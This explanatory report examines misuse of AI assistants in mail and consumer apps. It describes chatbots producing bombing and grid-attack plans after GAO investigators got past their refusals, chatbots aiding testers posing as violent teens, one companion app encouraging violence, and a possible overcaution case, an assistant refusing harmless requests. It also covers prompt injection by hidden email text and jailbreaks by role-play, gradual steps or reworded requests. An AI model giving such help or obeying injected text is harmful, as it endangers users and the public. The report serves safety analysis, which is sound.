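# Misuse of AI assistants built into email and consumer apps, and the safeguards beyond refusal

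## How an assistant built into an app handles a request

A built-in assistant is a language model that a company offers as a feature of another product, such as a mail program, a messaging app or a search page. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the answer appears inside the product, often drawing on the user's own messages and files. A model provider trains the model and offers access to it, and an app company puts the model into a product and decides what it can see and do there. One firm can play both roles, as Google does in Gmail. Microsoft relies on models from OpenAI and Anthropic for the assistant in its office programs.

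Gmail had 3 billion users in January 2026, according to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*. That month Google began rolling out free summaries of long email threads and free help with drafting replies, first in the United States. Paying subscribers could also ask questions about their whole inbox. In Outlook, Microsoft 365 Copilot can summarise a thread, suggest replies and propose follow-up meetings. Meta began offering its assistant, Meta AI, free across Europe in March 2025 inside Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, according to Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025).

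People can misuse these products, and outsiders can turn them against their users. Following a harmless request helps show where each problem starts. A tenant opens a mail program and types "summarise this week's mail from my landlord".

### From the typed request to the displayed answer

The app company's software, not the model, opens the mailbox and then passes the model a text to work on. Because the tenant has already signed in, the software can identify whose mail it is handling. It puts the typed sentence into a longer text that begins with the app's standing instructions. The app company writes these instructions in advance, and users do not normally see them. The instructions can set the assistant's tone or keep it to certain subjects. Microsoft calls this "metaprompting" and gives the example "communicate in the user's language of choice."

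Next the software looks for messages from the landlord and copies what it finds into the text, a step called grounding. Copilot searches through Microsoft Graph, a gateway to an organisation's mail, files and calendars, and Microsoft limits the search to what the signed-in user already has permission to open. Google's assistant, Gemini, likewise does not retrieve emails or documents that the user cannot access. *The life of a prompt*, by two Google product managers (Chilakapati and Camery, 2024), describes the same order, with retrieval within the user's permissions happening before the model runs. The permission check therefore happens outside the model, in conventional software.

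Microsoft 365 Copilot can fetch the landlord's emails at this step, but according to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, the similarly named Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat cannot fetch mail on its own. A tenant using Copilot Chat would have to paste in or upload the messages.

The model now receives one long text containing the standing instructions, the landlord's emails and the tenant's question, and it generates a summary. For other requests the model itself might decline, which is called a refusal. Model providers try to shape these decisions in training. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Neither app companies nor users can override a small set of hard rules, but a larger set of defaults can be overridden. For example, a default discourages abuse, but the model should generally write a mocking "roast" if a user asks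 for one. It should not help a user make a bomb, whatever the app's standing instructions contain. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between itself, the "operators" who build on its models, and end users. This kind of training gives models a strong tendency to follow the ranking, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

That is one reason for filters, which are separate programs that check a request or an answer and can block it. Microsoft runs filters on both in Copilot, and when a filter flags something, Copilot may withhold the answer or steer the conversation elsewhere. Microsoft also runs separate detectors for instructions hidden in the material that Copilot retrieves. Smaller app companies have more choice about filtering, and many of them reach a model through an API, the interface by which one company's software sends requests to another's. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends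 that these companies use its free moderation filter or build their own. Two apps that use the same model can therefore allow quite different things, and any filter will sometimes make mistakes.

The tenant's request needs only a search. But the assistant may have other tools, which are app functions the model can call, such as sending a message or creating a calendar entry. The model requests a tool, and the app's software carries out the request or rejects it. Copilot Cowork, which Microsoft builds on Anthropic's models, carries out tasks across Outlook, Teams and other programs. With Gmail's suggested replies, the assistant only writes a draft, which the user approves before it is sent. When Gemini does act, Google first checks for threats. If it detects something suspicious, it tells the user and leaves the content out, or blocks the action.

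By the time the summary appears on the screen, the product has usually made a record. Copilot Chat logs the question and the answer for the organisation's auditors before the user sees anything. Microsoft 365 Copilot keeps a chat history that the user can reread and delete. In organisational accounts, Google lets administrators keep Gemini conversations in Gmail and its sister programs for anything from 90 days to indefinitely. Google's *Here's how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026) seems to conflict with this, because it assures Gmail users that Gemini does not keep their data after a task. Both can be true if the assurance covers the mail that Gemini processes and the retention periods cover the conversation about it, but a saved conversation may still quote private mail, such as a tenant's emails about a rent dispute. Some assistants keep records in order to be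 more useful. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) describes a memory feature that stores certain details people share with Meta AI in one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger.

### Who controls each part, and what each company sees

When the app company and the model provider are separate firms, and the provider runs the model on its own servers, each firm can control and see roughly the following.

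| Part | Who controls it | What reaches the app company's systems | What reaches the model provider's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | App company | All of them | The text, with each request |
| Retrieved mail | App company, within the user's permissions | The whole mailbox | Only the messages copied into the request |
| Model and its refusals | Model provider | The answer | The request and the answer |
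| Filters | Either company, or both | Flags from its own filters | Flags from its own filters |
| Tools | App company | Every action | The model's calls for a tool, and any results sent back |
| Account records | App company; the provider keeps separate logs | The user's identity and history | Request text for a limited time, often with no name attached |

In work accounts, the customer's administrator can also control some of the assistant's settings. Google lets administrators stop Gemini from searching Gmail for background material, and Microsoft lets them adjust some of Copilot's filters.

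How a request is handled also depends on whose machines run the model. Microsoft runs some OpenAI models itself on its Azure cloud service, and in July 2026 it added models that OpenAI operates. Microsoft (2026) told eligible customers that the setting for these models would turn on automatically from 24 July unless an administrator chose otherwise. Requests to Anthropic's models go to servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mostly in the United States, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft's contract terms still cover these requests, and Microsoft leaves Anthropic's models off by default in the European Union and the United Kingdom.

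Text can pass through a company's systems without any employee being able to read it. Google promises organisations that no human will review their Gemini content without permission. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API requests for up to 30 days to detect abuse. These logs may include the questions and answers, although approved customers can have that content excluded.

Under this division, the provider may notice a worrying request without knowing who typed it, while the app company knows the account but may be unable to recognise what it is doing. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that app companies attach a scrambled identifier for each user. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some misuse shows up only across several interactions, and previewed an automated system that looks for patterns in related requests. The app company would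 receive the full alert, and OpenAI would learn only its category and severity. Anthropic had taken a blunter approach with its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, requiring business customers to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It later moved to soften the rule.

### Harmful, illegal and unauthorised information

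The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, briefly describes misuse in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025). Its examples of harmful content include advice that helps people build weapons, commit crimes or hurt themselves, and it also warns about systems that disclose sensitive personal or business data. For built-in assistants, harmful, illegal and unauthorised uses are worth separating because the same safeguard will not catch all of them.

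Harmful information helps someone do damage. For example, the amount of a common painkiller that injures the liver is printed in pharmacology textbooks, and a nurse or a worried parent has good reason to ask for it, but it can also help a person in crisis hurt themselves. A safeguard based only on legality would miss this risk, since information may be lawful to publish and still be harmful in use. Blocking the whole subject would keep the parent from getting an answer.

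The law usually forbids using illegal information and, more rarely, having it. A letter that imitates a bank and asks customers for their passwords becomes fraud when someone sends it to deceive people. Possessing images of child sexual abuse, however, is itself a crime in many countries. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent cases, so it keeps any images its scanner flags so that a person can review them, even when it has agreed to retain nothing from a customer.

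Unauthorised information is data that the person receiving it has no right to see. Suppose the landlord has also emailed the tenant's neighbour about the neighbour's unpaid rent. The email contains nothing dangerous or illegal, and the neighbour is allowed to read it, but the tenant is not. Its wording gives a filter or the model little indication that the tenant shouldn't see it. The permission check at the retrieval step protects the neighbour, and if that check fails, the later safeguards will probably let the email through as ordinary correspondence.

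### Bypasses, silent safeguards and disclosures

A bypass is when a user gets an answer that an existing refusal or filter should have prevented, usually by changing how they ask. GAO's examples include role-play, approaching the goal gradually through innocent-looking steps, and using a second AI system to reword a request until one version works. GAO says this weakness exists because generative AI cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones. It also cites a finding by the US standards institute NIST, among others, that nobody can fully secure an AI system.

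Sometimes the safeguard never reacts to a harmful request. The app company may have installed no filter for the subject, or the request may look like routine office work. A polite reminder about overdue rent reads the same whether a property firm or a swindler asked for it, so the swindler needs no technical skill or disguise. Calling this a bypass would wrongly imply that the user had to outwit a safeguard. It would also lead to the wrong fix, because a filter that better resists trick wording will still let the plain request through.

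A product can also expose data, by design or through a fault, while every refusal and filter works as intended. If an employer has left the payroll folder open to all staff, an assistant that respects permissions will retrieve salaries from it for any employee who asks. The cause may instead be a fault, such as a programming error that makes the retrieval step ignore a restriction, but that makes little difference to the person whose data has leaked. Such leaks need to be fixed in the permissions and the product's defaults. For example, Google's Gemini by default does not draw on an organisation's mail and stored documents when someone works on a file that people outside the organisation can open, so that internal material does not end up in text outsiders can read.

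Prompt injection is text in an email, file or web page that an assistant wrongly treats as an instruction. Its target is the person using the assistant, whereas in a bypass that person is the one misusing it. For example, one of this week's emails might come from a stranger posing as the landlord and contain a sentence meant for the assistant, perhaps in lettering the tenant cannot see. When the tenant asks for the same summary as before, the software copies the stranger's email into the same text as the standing instructions and the question. The model has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from email content. Microsoft describes such attacks as tricking models into unauthorised actions "without any direct user input". The harm depends largely on the assistant's tools. An assistant that can only summarise might give the tenant a false summary, whereas one that can send mail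 might send the tenant's correspondence to the stranger.

Microsoft tests Copilot separately for "direct" jailbreaks, in which the user tries to bypass the safeguards, and "indirect" ones, in which the attempt arrives in content the assistant processes. The company running the product needs to respond to them differently, because suspending the account behind a harmful request is reasonable if the account holder wrote it but punishes the victim if the instruction came from a stranger's email.

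## Why built-in assistants put harmful information within reach of more people

A company can respond to a bypass or a prompt injection once it notices one. A broader worry is that assistants will help more people do harm because so many people now have one. The argument is that assistants reach people who never looked for a specialist tool, combine facts scattered across many places, explain them at the reader's level and in the reader's language, and answer follow-up questions.

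### The four premises

Reach is the easiest factor to document. More than 1 billion people were using ChatGPT each week by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By early November, OpenAI's Adam Fry was putting the figure at 1.2 billion, according to Schwartz's *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026). Those people chose to open a chatbot, but many others come across an assistant while doing something else. AI Mode, the conversational part of Google's search engine, has more than 1 billion monthly users, according to Pichai's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg told investors that 3.6 billion people use at least one of the company's apps each day, and that people use Meta AI most in WhatsApp.

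It is harder to find out how many people use an assistant only because it was already there. When Zuckerberg told shareholders that Meta AI had a billion monthly users, eNCA's *Meta AI bot used a billion times monthly* noted that nobody could tell how many had sought it out. Google's figure of a billion for its Gemini app, by contrast, leaves out AI Mode and the Gemini features in Gmail and Docs, as 林 (2026) pointed out in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*.

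*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February. About half used chatbots, but six in ten said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results. So roughly one adult in ten, at least, reads answers written by a language model without using a chatbot.

The other premises describe what makes assistants useful. Suppose a washing machine keeps stopping mid-cycle. The owner has a manual with a table of error codes, a parts diagram and a German forum thread about the fault. An assistant can turn these into one explanation in plain English. If the owner replies that there is no filter behind the front panel, the assistant can suggest where else to look, which a printed manual can't do. Google makes a similar case for Gmail's inbox search, saying that finding an old quote for a bathroom renovation used to require a "power searcher".

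A person planning harm gets the same kind of help as other users unless a safeguard prevents it. Follow-up questions probably matter most to beginners, whose attempts go wrong in ways that no general guide covers. The assistant's mistakes also hold beginners back most when it answers these questions, because someone who needs a correction usually can't tell whether it is right.

### A simple model

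The argument can be written as a multiplication:

people who succeed = users × share with harmful intent × share of those who succeed

The following invented numbers illustrate how the terms interact. If 1 in 100,000 of 100 million users wants to do a particular kind of harm, that is 1,000 people. If 2% of them succeed using the internet alone, 20 people do the harm. If an assistant raises the success rate to 6%, 60 people do. This increase is the uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an assistant than with the internet alone. If safeguards then stop half of the 60, 30 people still do the harm, 10 more than before the assistant existed.

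Because the terms are multiplied together, an error in any one of them changes the result by the same factor. If the share of people with harmful intent were 1 in 10,000, the assistant would raise the total from 200 to 600, which is still a tripling. Someone could therefore know quite accurately how much an assistant multiplies a harm without knowing whether that means 40 extra cases or 400.

The model also includes the number of people but not how much damage each one does. Forty more people sending fraudulent emails is a problem for banks and the police, but one more person able to kill many people could outweigh everything else in the calculation. Each kind of harm needs its own estimate of intent and success, because a single figure for "misuse" would hide the cases that matter most.

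### How many users, and how many mean harm

Companies regularly publish only one of the model's terms, the number of users, and even this doesn't quite fit the model. Google's monthly figure counts anyone who opened the Gemini app once in the month. Adding the companies' totals would count many people several times. The same February survey produced the table accompanying Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, in which the shares of adults using each of seven chatbots add up to 116%. Since only about half of adults use any chatbot, the average user must use more than two.

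The share of users with harmful intent, 1 in 100,000, is a guess. People are unlikely to admit to such intent in a survey, and a company sees requests rather than intentions, so a worried parent's question about painkillers looks the same as a poisoner's. Counting closed accounts doesn't give the true share either, because it leaves out everyone the company failed to notice and includes some people who meant no harm. Harmful intent is surely rare for the gravest crimes but much less rare for petty fraud or snooping on a colleague, so the figure could be far too high for some harms and far too low for others.

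The people who gain access through built-in assistants may also be less likely to intend harm, which would weaken the argument. Someone with a settled plan will find a tool, and general chatbots are already free and easy to find, so adding an assistant to that person's mail program changes little. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, six in ten adults who did not use chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason, and fewer than a third gave not knowing how. This suggests that difficulty of use was not the main thing keeping people away, and that built-in assistants mostly add users who didn't care enough to look for one. Some of them may still misuse an assistant on impulse, for instance to write a threatening message to a former partner during an argument. It therefore seems likely that building assistants into everyday apps adds more to casual misuse than to planned, serious crime,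 and that multiplying the full user count by a fixed rate of intent overstates the increase in serious crime.

### What search engines already supply

The 2% in the example stands for what people can manage without an assistant. For much harmful information, that starting point is already high, because search engines have indexed textbooks, court records and forums for decades. An assistant adds almost nothing when it repeats a single page that contains everything a person needs. It adds more when the facts are spread over many pages and the person has to recognise which ones are relevant and how they fit together. In the tests behind GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, four chatbots supplied information that "wasn't new", but they assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months.

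An assistant that saves someone weeks of work doesn't change whether a patient person succeeds, because that person would have reached the same result without it. It does change the outcome for people who would have given up, and nobody knows how many of them there are. The time saved may also let one person make several attempts, and a model that counts each person once would not include the extra attempts.

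Comparing assistants with search engines is becoming harder. Pichai said in July that Google had merged its AI summaries and AI Mode into one search experience, so a person who uses "only a search engine" may now be reading a model's answer. People also use chatbots as search engines. Fry put ChatGPT's volume of search-like queries at about a fifth of Google's, although, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two. Researchers measuring what an assistant adds have to decide whether their comparison group may read AI summaries. If it may, the measured difference will shrink, even though AI is helping both groups.

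Besides information, many crimes require money, materials, practical skill or a willingness to risk prison, and an assistant supplies none of these. The success rate in the model is the share of people who find correct information multiplied by the share of those who can act on it. If 10% of the 1,000 people find correct information and 20% of those can act on it, 20 succeed, as in the original example. If an assistant raises the first share to 30%, 60 succeed. But if only 1% of informed people can act, the same assistant raises the total from 1 to 3, because practical obstacles still stop nearly all of the additional informed people.

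How much the obstacles that remain after someone has the information limit the risk depends on the harm. They matter a great deal for a weapon that someone has to build. They matter less for a fraudulent email, because the text is a large part of the work. They hardly matter when an employee asks an office assistant for a colleague's salary, because disclosing the salary is itself the harm.

Experiments can address the success rate better than any other term in the model. For a few tasks, researchers have run controlled trials that gave some volunteers an assistant and others only the internet. But the volunteers may be better educated or less determined than actual criminals, and a trial usually stops short of the harmful act. The results are therefore better evidence about the ratio between the two groups' success rates than about the rates themselves, the 2% and the 6%.

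Search engines also limit how much harm a safeguard can prevent. People can still search the internet after an assistant refuses them, which the example's figure of 30 ignores. If safeguards turn away 500 of the 1,000 people, and 2% of those 500 succeed by searching, 10 more people do the harm, in addition to the 30 who had the assistant's help, for a total of 40. No safeguard on an assistant can reduce the total below 20, the number who would succeed by searching alone.

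### Whether a record of the conversation deters people

A person can read a book in a library without leaving any trace. Someone who asks an assistant for the same information has usually signed in, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all store conversation histories by default, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*. A series of follow-up questions may also reveal more than a borrowed book would, including what the person is planning and how far they have got. These records could mean that fewer people succeed, either because they are afraid to ask or because someone catches them in time.

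The size of this effect is unknown. A record deters only people who know about it and think someone might read it, and it leads to an arrest only if a company or the police read it. Search engines also keep a history for signed-in users, so in this respect an assistant differs more from a library than from an ordinary web search.

In May 2026 Meta began offering an incognito mode for Meta AI in WhatsApp, which runs the model in a sealed part of Meta's servers and saves no copy of the conversation. In July Zuckerberg said that "even Meta can't see" these conversations. The assistant should still refuse harmful requests in this mode, according to The AI Track's *WhatsApp Adds Incognito Chat for Private Meta AI Conversations*. But if it fails to refuse one, Meta has no stored conversation to check afterward. The Next Web adds that researchers have periodically shown ways to extract data from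 similar sealed systems, and that no court has yet tested whether Meta could be made to hand over such chats. For most users the mode is a real gain in privacy, but it also removes one reason to expect that a criminal would run more risk using an assistant than using a library.

### Trying another assistant

When a company reports that it stops half of all harmful requests, it has measured only its own product. A person whose request is refused may ask again in different words or open a competitor's app. The average American chatbot user already uses more than two, so switching often takes no more than a tap. ChatGPT's share of the prompts Americans typed into seven assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%, according to figures from the measurement firm Comscore reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).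 Comscore did not publish its margins of error, and the figures don't show why people moved, but they do show that few users have a strong tie to one company.

Switching to another assistant helps a person only if assistants differ in what they refuse, and they have differed a great deal. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested ten widely used models on 5,747 requests for help with 269 types of offence, all based on real court judgments. On the requests based on American cases, the share of answers that gave no unlawful help ranged from 25% for Mistral's Magistral to 85% for a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then among the most popular models, scored 57%. Another language model graded the answers, and people checked its work. Newer models have since replaced these, so the percentages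 are out of date, but each company still decides for itself what its assistants refuse.

A safeguard prevents less misuse when people who are refused can switch to another assistant. In the invented example, one assistant turns away 500 of the 1,000 people. Suppose all 500 then try a second assistant, which also turns away half. In total, 750 people get help from an assistant, and 45 of them succeed. The other 250 fall back on searching, and 5 of them succeed, for a total of 50. If the second assistant refuses nobody, the number who succeed returns to 60 and the first company's safeguard has prevented nothing, though the company could still truthfully report that it turned away half the people who asked.

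This calculation probably overstates the chance of getting help with the worst crimes. It treats the two refusals as unrelated, but different models will often refuse the same dangerous requests. Wang and colleagues found that models gave less help with severe crimes, particularly violent ones, than with common lesser offences such as illegal gambling. Two apps built on the same model will also tend to refuse the same things. Some people give up after one refusal, especially those acting on impulse, and these are the people built-in assistants are most likely to have added to the pool of potential misusers. A refusal may also give the company a reason to look at the account before its owner goes elsewhere.

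A determined person can also download a publicly available model, such as the version of Llama in that test, and run it on their own computer, where no company filters the requests or keeps a log. This takes slightly more skill than opening an app, and the models that fit on a home computer are weaker than the best commercial ones, so it suits some tasks much better than others.

Unauthorised information, such as a colleague's salary, is the exception. If the office assistant refuses to reveal it, an employee cannot get it from a rival chatbot, which has no access to the employer's files.

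## What consumer chatbots have told testers and attackers

The invented example above assumed that an assistant's safeguards turn away half of the people who mean harm. Testers have posed as such people to see how real products respond. GAO did this in the spring of 2026, a few months after the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, did it with the broadcaster CNN. Both tests mainly covered general chatbots, but CCDH and CNN also included three assistants built into larger products.

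### GAO's covert test

Senator Maggie Hassan, the ranking member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, had asked GAO to look into malicious uses of AI. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing intended to kill many people, and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. It picked the four most popular AI platforms as of April 2026 based on usage statistics (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. The published results identify each platform only by a letter, so readers can't tell which company's chatbot produced which plan.

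All four produced a plan in under 12 hours, each with a method and specific places. The two bombing plans also gave an exact date and time, while one of the grid plans gave only a season. Both bombing plans suggested ways to avoid police attention, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so the 12-hour figure does not predict how long a beginner would take.

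GAO calls the plans "viable" based on checks that stopped well short of an attack. Its investigators agreed with experts on which parts they could check safely, then did research, carried out surveillance and interviewed specialists, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. They found that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have blocked the view, according to Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. An attacker who visited these places would probably notice the mistakes, as the investigators did. A beginner would find it much harder to spot a mistake in technical instructions, and even an expert who only reads the instructions may miss a fault that appears when someone tries to follow them.

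GAO timed the hours the chatbots took to assemble existing information, but not the "weeks or months" it says the work would otherwise take. No second team tried to write the same plans with a search engine, so the longer figure is a judgement that may well be right but that the test provides no evidence for.

Safeguards reacted on all four platforms, but the investigators got past them with common techniques that GAO chose not to publish. GAO counts refusing a request, removing information and suspending an account all as reactions. According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), which relays reporting by the broadcaster MS NOW, every chatbot refused at first. One later locked the investigators' account, but only after giving them the information. Another erased parts of a conversation about weaknesses in the grid, possibly by mistake.

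A late suspension doesn't keep the information from the user, but it may still help if it leads someone at the company to read the conversation and call the police before anyone acts on the information. An accidental deletion shouldn't count as a safeguard, because nobody could rely on it happening again.

Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, told reporters that the safeguards "failed", whereas GAO's written report says that they reacted and that investigators then circumvented them. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the press coverage, found that news outlets split the same way. The difference matters to a company trying to fix the problem. If a chatbot recognises and declines a dangerous request but gives way when the user comes back with a different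 story, better recognition of dangerous topics won't help much. The company needs a way to make the original request count against the later ones.

### How much four tests can show

GAO tested each platform once. This shows that someone can obtain such a plan from each of them, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often an attempt would succeed. A platform that provides a plan in only one out of 20 attempts would still have a 5% chance of failing a single test, so one failure can't rule out that a platform is usually robust.

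Pooling the results helps a little, if we assume that all four platforms were equally easy to get past. If each attempt had a 47% chance of success, four successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time. By the usual statistical standard, then, four out of four is compatible with any success rate from about 47% upward. Even 47% isn't very reassuring, because an attacker who made two independent attempts would succeed at least once about 72% of the time.

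These figures apply to GAO's investigators rather than to the public. The investigators knew common bypass techniques, had a working day or more for each platform, and had no reason to fear arrest. A nervous beginner might give up at the first refusal, and a more experienced person might need less time. Random assignment doesn't make the figures apply more widely, since it only prevented GAO from choosing which platform faced which scenario. Two platforms per scenario are also too few to show whether chatbots guard better against helping with bombings or with grid attacks.

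### The companies' objections

The four companies had a chance to reply, and none denied that people can extract dangerous information from their products. According to Mascaro, Anthropic wrote that it does not dispute that a determined tester can do so by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but that it could not verify GAO's findings. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with companies that asked. GAO withheld details from the public to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat the tests or judge how much of each plan came from the chatbot and how much from the investigators' questions.

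The companies also objected that GAO had no control group attempting the same task with a search engine. This is a good objection to any claim about uplift. If a search engine would have led the investigators to equally good plans in 12 hours, the chatbots added nothing. Either way, the safeguards failed to prevent answers that the companies had built them to prevent.

Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said they had improved their models or safeguards since the spring. The report came out on 18 November, about half a year after the tests, which is long enough in this industry that the results may no longer describe what the four chatbots do. But companies can raise this objection to almost any careful test, because checking and publishing the results takes months. Showing that newer models are safer would require a new test with the same scenarios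 and similar testers.

SpaceXAI's narrower objection was that GAO had used a paid American account, which the company said has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules, according to Raw Story. It seems reasonable to treat paying customers as less risky on average, since they are easier to identify, but an attacker who buys a subscription may then face weaker safeguards than someone using the free version. Whether treating paid accounts differently makes sense depends on how often the company checks them and how quickly it can act on what it finds.

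GAO tested chatbots that people open directly. A mail program built on one of the same models could be stricter or laxer, depending on the app company's instructions and filters. The CCDH and CNN tests provide more direct evidence because they included some built-in assistants.

### The CCDH and CNN tests

In November and December 2025, CCDH and CNN tested ten chatbots while posing as 13-year-old boys, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The ten were ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, Snapchat's My AI, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, the search chatbot Perplexity, and two apps for talking with artificial characters or companions, Character.AI and Replika. Cueto reports in *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* that the researchers ran 18 scenarios, which included school shootings, bombings of religious buildings and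 assassinations.

The researchers gave each chatbot reasons to be suspicious, such as signs of racism, antisemitism, hatred of women or political anger, before asking about places and weapons. A question about a public building is usually harmless, and a chatbot that refused all such questions would be useless to tourists. The test therefore largely measured whether a chatbot would connect an ordinary question with the violent remarks before it.

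CCDH found that the chatbots helped in about three-quarters of all responses, and that eight of the ten helped in more than half of theirs. Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Only My AI and Claude refused more often than not. The overall average gives Replika as much weight as ChatGPT, which has far more users, so it doesn't show how often a typical chatbot user with the same questions would get help.

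The percentages are less precise than they look. Eighteen yes-or-no results can produce a score of 94% or 100%, but not 97%, so the researchers must have graded more than one response in each scenario. Responses in the same conversation tend to be similar, because a chatbot that has missed the warning signs once will probably miss them again. The evidence for each product may therefore be little more informative than 18 separate observations. With 18 observations, a chatbot that helps half the time could easily score anywhere between 27% and 73%. Chance might have put a product near the middle on the wrong side of 50%, but it can't plausibly explain the gap between Meta AI, at 97%, and My AI, at less than half.

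It is unclear how the users' stated age affected the results. An adult might have received more help than these accounts did from a product with stricter settings for teenagers, and about the same from one that did not adjust for age. Cueto describes the profiles as "including those of minors", which suggests that some accounts had adult ages. That would make sense for Claude, whose terms require users to be at least 18, but the test may then have differed slightly across the ten products.

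CCDH recorded whether chatbots discouraged violence separately from whether they refused to help. Claude discouraged the supposed attacker in 76% of its responses and often mentioned crisis or suicide-prevention helplines when it refused, according to ASIS. No other chatbot discouraged violence consistently. ChatGPT and DeepSeek sometimes discouraged it, although DeepSeek also wished one would-be attacker well, according to CCDH's summary of the study in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*. Character.AI explicitly encouraged violence in seven cases, according to the study passage quoted in *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*.

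Encouragement can do harm even when it contains no information. The earlier comparison with search engines works well for an address or a fact about a weapon, which a person could find elsewhere. It works less well when a companion app agrees with an angry teenager that someone deserves to be hurt, because a list of web pages doesn't reply like that. Character.AI's seven cases are too few to show how common such replies are. Nobody in the test was considering violence, so the study can't show whether such replies change behaviour.

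Several of the companies said they had made changes to improve safety since the tests, so the scores, like GAO's results, are limited evidence about today's products. The comparison between products may stay useful for longer, because it shows that some companies already had chatbots that usually declined the same kinds of request in late 2025. This makes it hard for the other companies to argue that building such a chatbot was technically infeasible.

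### Built-in assistants in the CCDH and CNN tests

Three of the ten products, Meta AI, My AI and Copilot, are assistants built into other software. My AI appears among a user's chats in Snapchat, and Microsoft builds Copilot, its general assistant, into Windows and its web browser. Copilot is a different product from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's office assistant, so the results don't show how that assistant would respond.

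Of the three built-in assistants, My AI was one of the two products in the study that usually refused, Meta AI was near the bottom of the ranking, and Copilot was among the eight products that helped in more than half of their responses. The standalone chatbots varied as widely, with Claude and Perplexity at the extremes. Building an assistant into another product evidently doesn't determine how it handles violent requests, though with only three built-in assistants, the study couldn't have detected a modest difference between them and the standalone chatbots.

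Snap built My AI on other companies' models, launching it in 2023 with OpenAI's technology and later adding Google's. Both companies' own chatbots, ChatGPT and Gemini, were among the eight that usually helped. If My AI was still using similar models in late 2025, Snap's standing instructions or filters probably account for at least part of the difference between its result and theirs. Snap has a motive to be strict because so many of its users are teenagers.

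My AI may also have done well because an assistant designed for short, friendly chats declines or deflects many complicated requests, including harmless ones. CCDH and CNN measured how products responded to people who appeared dangerous, which doesn't show how many ordinary users a product turns away, and a chatbot that refused everything would have come first. Testing whether My AI is better at recognising danger or merely less helpful would require asking it similar questions without the violent remarks and counting the false positives, meaning the legitimate requests it refuses.

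Perplexity's 100% comes from a tool that answers questions by searching the web and summarising what it finds, and an ordinary search engine would have answered many of the same questions about places. But Perplexity also had the earlier remarks in the conversation, while a search engine usually receives only a single query. That extra context gives an assistant a better chance of detecting that something is wrong, if its makers have trained it to use context for safety as well as relevance.

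### Why the two tests measure different things

The two studies' percentages aren't comparable, so combining them into one statistic, such as "chatbots help attackers between 75% and 100% of the time", would be misleading.

| | GAO | CCDH and CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Four general chatbots | Ten chatbots, three of them built into larger products |
| Amount of testing | One extended attempt per product | 18 scenarios |
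| Approach | Investigators worked to overcome safeguards | Researchers gave signs of violent intent, then asked for help |
| What counted as a result | A whole attack plan, which investigators partly checked | A response that gave assistance |
| Search-only comparison group | None | None |

GAO tested how well safeguards hold when a skilled person spends hours trying to bypass them. The CCDH and CNN tests exposed the silent safeguards described earlier. Many requests met no safeguard at all, so the testers had nothing to bypass. A product could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Claude usually refused CCDH's researchers, but GAO's investigators got a complete plan from it, as they did from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

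For someone acting on impulse, the CCDH and CNN results are the more worrying of the two, because that person is unlikely to spend 12 hours overcoming refusals. A patient planner can spend that long, so a chatbot that usually refuses the first request offers limited protection against planners if it eventually complies.

The two studies also count answers that differ in seriousness. A response that CCDH counted as assisting might contain a fact that takes seconds to find on a map, while GAO counted a plan that it considered sufficient for carrying out an attack. CCDH's figure of three-quarters of responses therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of would-be attackers obtained a workable plan. Despite GAO's result of four out of four, the chatbots refused some of the investigators' questions, and nobody has published how many.

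Neither study included a group that used only search, so neither can be used to estimate the uplift in the previous section's model. They do help estimate another part of that model, the share of harmful requests that safeguards stop. Safeguards stopped none of four attempts by persistent testers with GAO's skills, and about a quarter of responses to CCDH's testers, with very large differences between products. The example's figure of one half was too high in both cases, at least for the AI models of that time.

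### What assistants have contributed to real attacks

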